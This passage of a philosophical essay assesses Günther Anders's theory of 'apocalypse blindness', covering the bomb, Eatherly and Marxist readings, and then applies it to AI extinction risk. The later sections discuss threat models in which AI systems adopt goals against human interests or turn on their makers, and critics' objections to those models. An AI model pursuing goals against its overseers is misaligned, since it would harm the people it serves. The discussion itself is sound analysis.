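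Anders supports this account by citing the trials for crimes against humanity, in which defendants seemed hurt and even indignant that anyone held them personally responsible. He believes many were sincere, because they had behaved in the camps as they were used to behaving at work. This is weak evidence, because a man on trial for murder has every reason to say he played only a small part in a large organization.

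The making of the first atomic bombs supports him better, though only in part. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where most did not know that they were helping to produce uranium for a weapon. But the scientists at Los Alamos knew what they were building, and nearly all of them carried on, so ignorance of the purpose cannot explain their conduct. Another difficulty is that thousands of people may build and maintain a bomb, but very few can order its use, and a president who gives that order cannot claim that it was one small step among many.

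### Oracle machines and General MacArthur

Anders thinks people have also built devices to take over whatever responsibility remains. In §5 he calls computing machines "oracles". The person in charge feeds in the facts, waits for the answer and disclaims responsibility, since distrusting the machine would mean distrusting science. Such a calculation can show only which means are worth using and which losses are worth bearing. "Forbidden" then means only "a bad move", as in chess. Since only finite quantities can be entered, human life is entered as one too, and a large enough gain could outweigh it. Anders says the method has "annihilated" people before any bomb does.

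That conclusion is too strong. Whoever sets up the calculation can assign extinction a loss so large that no realistic gain outweighs it, or rule out in advance every plan that risks it. But no calculation can establish that they should. Anders is right that somebody has to make this judgement beforehand, and that when an answer looks precise, people can fail to notice that nobody did.

Anders illustrates the danger with a story in the first essay of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*. During the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war. His superiors left the decision to an "electric brain", which they fed with economic data about both sides but nothing about whether the war would be just. After a few seconds the machine calculated that the plan would be a losing business. MacArthur's career was over, and he became president of an office-machine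 company. Anders reads this as revenge on the machines, though he leaves open whether that part is "philosophy fiction".

The conflict was real. According to the historian Niall Ferguson, quoted by Forces News, MacArthur's aims included attacks on airfields in Manchuria, a blockade of the Chinese coast and up to fifty atomic bombs on Chinese cities. President Harry Truman feared losing control of the situation and dismissed him in April 1951. MacArthur did later chair Remington Rand, which made typewriters and one of the first commercial computers. But there is no good evidence for Anders's claim about the electric brain. He calls the affair an open secret and names no source, and the standard histories attribute the decision to Truman and his advisers.

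Military computing at the time may have made the story believable. According to Ghosts of DC's *Washington's First AI Panic Happened in 1950* (2026), a government computer in Washington called SEAC immediately began work on an Air Force planning project, and a newspaper called it an "electronic cerebrum". An Air Force general said it could complete in days planning that had formerly taken years, though such planning is far from deciding on war.

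The story has since changed in retelling. In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs writes that MacArthur himself fed the computer data to find out whether the United States should intervene in Korea at all. In Anders's version, others use the machine to overrule MacArthur. The difference matters because Anders wants to show a man losing his authority to a device. He concedes that the machine gave a more humane answer than the general, but replies that the defeat lay in putting the question to a thing and waiting for its verdict. The story makes his point clearly as a parable, but he presents it as the first time that humanity publicly degraded itself in this way, and it almost certainly did not happen.

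### Claude Eatherly

Anders later found a real example of his theory of the divided deed in Claude Eatherly, who took part in the bombing of Hiroshima. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly flew a weather plane over the city about an hour before the attack and reported that the sky was clear enough for bombing. Other planes were checking the alternative targets, so his report helped to settle which city would be destroyed, although he did not carry the bomb or choose to use it. After the war he committed forgery and break-ins and spent long periods in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas.

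Anders wrote to him there in June 1959, and they corresponded until 1961. He told Eatherly that people can now become "guiltlessly guilty", because an organisation can use them like screws in a machine for purposes they could not approve of if they could imagine them. The doctors considered Eatherly ill, but Anders thought his response was healthy. In his view, Eatherly could not get over what he had done because nobody could, and most people in his position avoided the problem by not trying. Anders interpreted even the crimes as attempts to get the punishment Eatherly was denied by a country that regarded him as a hero. He later contrasted Eatherly with Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the camps and pleaded that he had only been a part of the machinery. Eatherly had also been a part of a machine, but he refused to use that as an excuse.

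Others disputed this portrait. Newspapers had already exaggerated Eatherly's role, sometimes reporting that he had led the raid. In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie argued that Eatherly's remorse was largely a legend. He said reporters and peace campaigners had built it up and Eatherly had gone along with it. Ronnie Dugger gave a more sympathetic account in *Dark Star* (1967).

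The letters cannot settle the dispute, because Eatherly's agreement with Anders is not independent evidence. Eatherly was a patient writing to a famous admirer who had already explained Eatherly's guilt to him in the first letter. If Huie was right, Anders lost his best example of a man who recovered his conscience after doing one part of a divided task. Eatherly's mission would still be an example of divided work, since his report on the clouds helped to destroy a city regardless of how he felt about it.

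### Political change or fixed faculties

The two explanations of apocalypse blindness differ on whether political reform could reduce it. If people fail to grasp the danger because they have no say in it and never see the purpose of their work, giving them a say and showing them the purpose should help. If they fail because human feeling cannot grow, such reform would leave them as blind as before.

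Surprisingly, Anders is more pessimistic about the cause that people created, the organisation of work. He leaves open whether people's capacity to feel can grow, but he writes in §18 that nobody can imagine a different way of organising production, or even where to look for a remedy. Yet he ends the essay by calling for a public oath of non-cooperation, which makes sense only if people can refuse to do their part.

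The explanations also differ in whose blindness they can explain. Limited faculties would affect a president as much as a miner, but powerlessness would not, because a president has a say and the matter concerns him. So the second explanation works best for ordinary citizens and workers. For the people who control the weapons, Anders has to rely on the Promethean gap or the belief in progress.

Marxist readers disagree about how political the diagnosis is. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that a failure common to all classes and rooted in human nature leaves no room for the conflict between workers and capitalists. Many Marxists had regarded the factory as a school where workers learned solidarity, but Anders calls it "the birthplace of the conformist". He also thought it absurd to separate a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a proletarian one. Dawsey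 asks what has become of competition and the pursuit of profit in this account, and which social force would resist the rule of machines. Fuchs places Anders much closer to Marx. He reads Anders as extending Marx's idea of alienation from the factory to the whole world, and holds that for Anders society and technology shape each other equally.

The essay partly supports each of them. Anders lists property relations among the causes of powerlessness, which supports Fuchs. But he also says that mediality prevails equally in Detroit, Wuppertal and Stalingrad, which is a good argument against both readers, since the Soviet Union had abolished private capital and built the hydrogen bomb anyway. Dawsey's question about resistance is harder to answer, because if work turns everyone into a conformist, it is difficult to see who would take the oath.

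### Who "we" are

A related complaint is that Anders hides the people who are actually guilty by blaming "humanity". Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* says he saw a common global condition that transcends the rivalries between states. A critic could say that the states with the bomb would like everyone to believe this.

Anders concedes the main point in §8, where he rejects talk of humanity's suicide, and he goes further in §19. He argues that intentions no longer count with a deed of this size. Until the owner of the bomb gets rid of it, others should judge him as if he meant to do what it can do. This reverses the legal maxim that doubt favours the accused. The standard does identify the guilty, but it is harsh, and Anders restricts it to this one case.

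The confusion largely disappears if one separates two uses of "we". Everyone may be a victim of a nuclear war, but only a few people can start one. A problem remains with the guilt that Anders assigns to those who know about the danger and fail to warn others. In §17 he says that powerlessness keeps people from taking in the danger, and it seems unfair to blame them for a blindness that their situation produced. He can answer that silence is not inevitable, since he made an exception for those who expressly resist. That answer is fair to a professor or a journalist, but less fair to a factory worker who would lose his job for speaking out.

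### Auschwitz and Hiroshima

Anders repeatedly connects the bomb with the extermination camps. He says that the camp employee, horrible as it sounds, worked rather than acted, and he expects that anyone planning another genocide could rely on the same cooperation. In an endnote he writes that the Americans hurried to build the bomb because they feared Hitler would use one first, and he likens what became of this precaution to catching the enemy's disease. He calls the mass killings at Hiroshima and Nagasaki "twin events" of Hitler's organised exterminations.

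One can object that this ignores important differences between the two. The Nazis murdered Jews because they wanted no Jews to exist, and they continued even when the killing brought no military advantage. The American government bombed two cities in a war against a state and stopped when that state surrendered. One can condemn the bombings and still see that the aims were different. Mediality may explain why so many people cooperated in the Holocaust, but it cannot explain why the victims were Jews. Explaining that requires the history of antisemitism, which plays no part in the argument of §18. Many of the killers also shot their victims at close range and saw what they were doing.

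In Anders's defence, his comparison in §18 concerns how people took part, and he has a practical reason for making it. Those who treat the camps as a unique aberration will assume that the danger has passed, but the habits of work that made cooperation easy survived the war. This defence justifies comparing the clerks, technicians and drivers in the two cases, but not the phrase "twin events", which equates the crimes themselves.

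## How writers on extinction and AI use Anders, and whether the comparison holds

Anders applied the lesson of the camps to the bomb, and later writers have used his ideas to discuss climate change and AI. Brewer (2026) writes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* that philosophers concerned with extinction and existential risk are "currently rediscovering" him. Few of them simply adopt his diagnosis of apocalypse blindness, and some use his other ideas to criticize the people who warn of extinction.

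### Historians and critics of existential-risk research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s, and a field of research grew up around it. Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), uses Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Anders to examine that field. Hecker finds that its members believe they are almost alone with their concerns. In 2009, for example, Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on the subject in recent years. Hecker replies that philosophers had discussed the deeper questions about technology and human agency long before, and complains that the field does not know these predecessors. The argument rests on resemblance and does not show that Bostrom, or later writers such as Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, took anything from Anders.

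Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means. Their sketch of the existential tradition includes Heidegger and his student Hans Jonas but leaves out Anders, so even critics who look for forerunners can miss him.

Émile Torres seems to know Anders's work. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) traces the idea of extinction from the ancient Greeks to the present. Its first chapter, "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom", has almost the same title as an Anders essay that the magazine e-flux published in English as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (2019). Anders meant an end with nothing after it, neither God's kingdom nor a better society. The phrase suits a history of extinction, but it describes the kind of end people face and does not explain why they fail to fear it.

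Hecker draws on Anders the most, mainly on his idea of "Promethean shame", the shame people feel at being less perfect than their machines. Some writers on existential risk worry that technology will soon allow a single person to cause a global disaster. The astronomer Martin Rees has imagined growing pressure to identify dangerous people and stop them in advance. Bostrom has discussed global surveillance, and the ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have considered drugs or genetic changes that would make people more moral. Hecker thinks these proposals reverse means and ends, since technology was supposed to serve people and they would alter people so that technology can safely continue.

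This is a good criticism of anyone who treats technical progress as fixed and human nature as the thing to adjust. But it is awkward for Anders, who also gave up hope that people would make less and asked them to stretch their feelings instead. He wanted them to do this freely, which sets his proposal apart from surveillance or drugs. The criticism also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Hecker grants that if the researchers are right, people may have to change to survive.

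### Mourning tomorrow's dead

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy uses Anders for a different purpose, to find a way to make people believe in a catastrophe before it comes. He relies on a parable in which Anders retells the story of Noah. Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd asks who has died. Noah answers that many have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn them today because nobody will be left to do it afterwards. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

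Dupuy argues that people should act as if the catastrophe were already fated, look back on it from the future and ask what they ought to have done, a method he calls "enlightened doomsaying". Ware (2020), in *Nothing but the End to Come?*, considers this a dead end and compares it to a patient's dread of a breakdown that has already happened. In Ware's view, the pandemic and the climate crisis show that the disasters have arrived, so nobody needs to pretend they are fated, and the task is to stop the capitalism that causes them.

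Ware's objection is stronger for climate change than for the bomb, because people can already observe heat waves and floods, while no part of a general nuclear war has taken place. A pandemic that kills millions is not a small sample of extinction either, because Anders distinguished sharply between many deaths and the death of everyone. Dupuy has a more serious problem, because the ark is useless if the flood really is fated, and people may not be frightened if they only pretend that it is. The parable works without this paradox, because the carpenter understands the prophecy as an ordinary warning. He comes because Noah has moved him and he thinks an ark would help.

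The story also improves on the exercises for the imagination that Anders proposed in 1956, which he said could not be communicated. Noah does communicate something, and the carpenter's actions that evening show that Noah succeeded, whatever the carpenter may feel.

### Anders in writing on AI

The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied Anders to the AI industry in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), whose subtitle includes the phrase "moral atrophy". Schwarz thought predictions of miracles or horrors from intelligent machines were increasingly exaggerated. In a later conversation with the podcast host Hobson, Schwarz called the gap between today's AI and people's moral imagination "a steep abyss".

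The full English translation brought more such readings. The Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders Today* is a series of essays by scholars on what the book means now. One of them, *Technological Totalitarianism*, describes people who measure themselves by the speed and efficiency of machines and so lose the ability to answer for what they do. It calls this a "philosophical obsolescence", which it expressly distinguishes from the physical disappearance of human beings. In another essay, Pollmann thinks the word "obsolescence" fits the present because people fear for their professional skills. A third, *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, applies the Promethean gap to ChatGPT and even to spell checkers, supposedly because people "go blank" when faced with them. That stretches the idea too far. People may trust a spell checker out of laziness, and a corrected spelling mistake doesn't have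 the kind of effects Anders was writing about, which were too large to imagine or mourn.

Robert Bellafiore's September 2026 essay in Compact comes closest to Anders's idea of apocalypse blindness. Bellafiore observes that employees of the leading AI companies say their machines threaten humanity's existence but keep building them. He writes that most people find this absurd but that Anders would not have been surprised. He also worries that people will get used to AI as they got used to the light bulb, and that an engineer might release a model that turns against its makers as thoughtlessly as a pilot once helped to destroy a city.

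Public Discourse (2026) similarly extends Anders's "whether" question from the bomb to AI and to transhumanism, the project of improving human beings by technology. Brewer's article suggests a difficulty with this, because Anders held that the bomb was the last real novelty in history and that nothing later could change the human situation as deeply. Brewer finds this contradictory, since Anders recognises that one invention can transform the basic conditions of human life but denies that events in general can do so. Anyone who thinks AI has changed these conditions again has to side with Brewer against Anders. This seems reasonable, as Anders gave no good reason why there could be only one such invention.

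Sceptics of AI extinction risk also cite Anders. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people overestimate the danger of an armed, autonomous AI wiping out humanity, and underestimate existing dangers such as the loss of privacy and deepfakes. She writes that disruptive technologies from the steam engine to nuclear energy have long provoked existential fears, and that Anders called this "the antiquatedness of man". But his phrase refers to people lagging behind their products, and he complained that people feared the bomb too little. Nuclear weapons are also a poor example of a false alarm, since they are still dangerous.

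### A similar diagnosis from psychology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, reached conclusions close to Anders's in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), though he drew on experimental psychology and did not cite Anders. He too thought that people's feelings cannot keep pace with a rising death toll. He also noticed that thinking about extinction seems to put people into a different mode of thought. Someone who would never hurt a child may hear of a threat to everyone and say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

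The chapter also describes an experiment that parallels Anders's point about responsibility that nobody holds. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

Since Yudkowsky started from different evidence, his agreement gives Anders some support. But he also described errors that make people believe too much. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The added detail made the story easier to imagine, and the second group gave the higher probability, even though two events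 together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

### Imagination and likelihood

Anders hardly considered errors of this kind, and they matter a great deal for AI. People who dismiss extinction by AI sometimes say they cannot see how it would happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rightly replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real risk.

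The example shows that failing to imagine a danger is no evidence against it. But the failure isn't evidence for the danger either, because people can list many inconceivable things that later happened but can't list all the ones that never did. So even if everyone suffered from apocalypse blindness, nobody could infer from it how likely the apocalypse is.

A vivid imagination can also mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence among the conditions for such a catastrophe. If each of these five has an 80% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are met is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who finds every step convincing will probably think the catastrophe more likely than that. A 33% chance would still be terrifying, and other routes to the same outcome would add to it, but people have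 to estimate these figures and cannot infer them from how real the story seems.

Anders could recommend more imagination without worrying much that it would make people dread something unlikely, because anyone who pictured a city destroyed by an atomic bomb was picturing something that had happened twice. With AI, the same exercise could make people feel the full horror of an event that may be unlikely.

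### The bomb as a fact and AI as a forecast

By 1956 governments had used the bomb in war, tested much larger ones and measured the blast and the fallout. But human extinction from nuclear war was still a forecast, as extinction from AI is, and it remains disputed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at roughly 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. These are one philosopher's estimates, but they show that a person can take extinction very seriously and still think Anders focused on the lesser danger.

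Forecasts of extinction from nuclear war and from AI differ in how much they add to what people have observed. A forecast about nuclear war scales up known effects to judge whether anyone could survive them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two main routes by which AI might end humanity. The first is through accidents and misuse, and the second is through AI systems adopting goals that conflict with human interests. The second usually assumes a system at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, and may also involve an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier.

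Critics dispute these steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines each link from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal goals, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the unstated assumptions behind claims about such risks. Spiegel objects that the steady growth of computing power is an economic and technical regularity, not a law of nature, and would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Evidence that AI was greatly speeding up its own development would support the first link, but researchers would still have to show that the resulting systems would have dangerous goals and the means to kill everyone.

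Anders assumed that people knew what the bomb would do but failed to feel it. Well-informed people disagree about what AI will do, which weakens the comparison in an important way. Someone who is calm because she has studied the arguments for AI risk and rejected them may be wrong about what AI will do, but she does not have knowledge that she fails to feel.

The outcomes also differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. Anders's statement that humanity as a whole can be killed covers only extinction. His writing on obsolescence is a better guide to disempowerment than his essay on the bomb.

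AI gives more reason for hope than the bomb in one respect, because the more powerful systems that people fear most do not exist yet, and companies could decide not to build them. Bellafiore suggests that AI, like the bomb, is now a fact that nobody can wish away, but this is true only of the systems that already exist. Making less is therefore at least possible for AI, although rivalry between companies and states makes it difficult.

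### Warnings from the people who build AI

In 1956 Anders complained that people avoided the subject of the bomb, but the leaders of AI companies talk openly about extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in the European Parliament that September. In YouGov's polls in the first half of 2025, roughly four in ten American adults said they were concerned that AI might end the human race.

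The signatures don't refute apocalypse blindness, because the term covers failing to fear the danger or act on it as well as failing to mention it, and the signatories kept building AI. Anders might have called this knowing without comprehending. Signing a statement takes little effort and answering a poll takes even less, and the rankings that Coleman and colleagues collected suggest that poll answers are a poor guide to people's priorities.

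The companies' conduct could have other explanations, however. A director may fully understand the danger but believe that a less careful rival would build the same system if his company stopped. In that case, no director can end the race alone, and stretching their imaginations would not change that. They would need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep. States with nuclear weapons are in a similar position, and Anders paid too little attention to it.

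The warnings may also serve the interests of those who make them. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* charges that talk of superintelligence does "political work" by drawing attention away from the harm existing systems do. This may be true of some speakers. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be correct, and many people who signed the statement had nothing to sell.

These explanations imply different behavior, so one can partly tell them apart. A director trapped in a race should welcome a verifiable agreement to slow down and be willing to make sacrifices for it. A director who only wanted attention should lose interest when the agreement threatens profits. Someone who knows the danger without comprehending it might not object to the agreement but never work to bring it about.

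### Whether any evidence could answer the charge

"Blindness" could be used to explain any reaction to the threat. Calm people can be called blind, people who give warnings can be said to know without comprehending, and frightened people can be said not to be frightened enough. Anders invites this problem when he says that nobody adequately comprehends a nuclear war, because a standard that nobody can meet does not distinguish those who see from those who are blind.

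*On the Soul and Its Discontents* also uses Anders's Promethean gap to explain why people treat microplastics and "forever chemicals" as fictions. But people deny such things for many reasons, including bad information and distrust of officials. *Günther Anders as Prophet*, from the same series, compares the dismissal of Anders in the 1950s with the dismissal of those who warn about AI today. But people ridicule false prophets too, so ridicule doesn't help anyone judge whether a warning is true.

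At the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky warned that knowing about biases makes it easy to find them in anyone who disagrees. He sensibly advised showing first that the other person is wrong about the facts, since a psychological explanation is useful only after that.

The charge of apocalypse blindness can be tested by comparing people's actions with their own beliefs about the danger, since nobody knows its true size. Suppose an executive thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of 800 million lives in a population of about eight billion. Suppose also that she would close a factory at once if it had a 10% chance of killing a thousand people, but refuses to delay a new AI system by a month. She needs to explain the difference. She might show that a delay would not reduce the risk, or that the system would probably save more lives than it endangers. If she has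 no such answer and has never looked for one, "apocalypse blindness" is a fair description.

She could pass this test, so evidence can refute the charge. It does not apply to someone who puts the chance at one in a million and can explain why.
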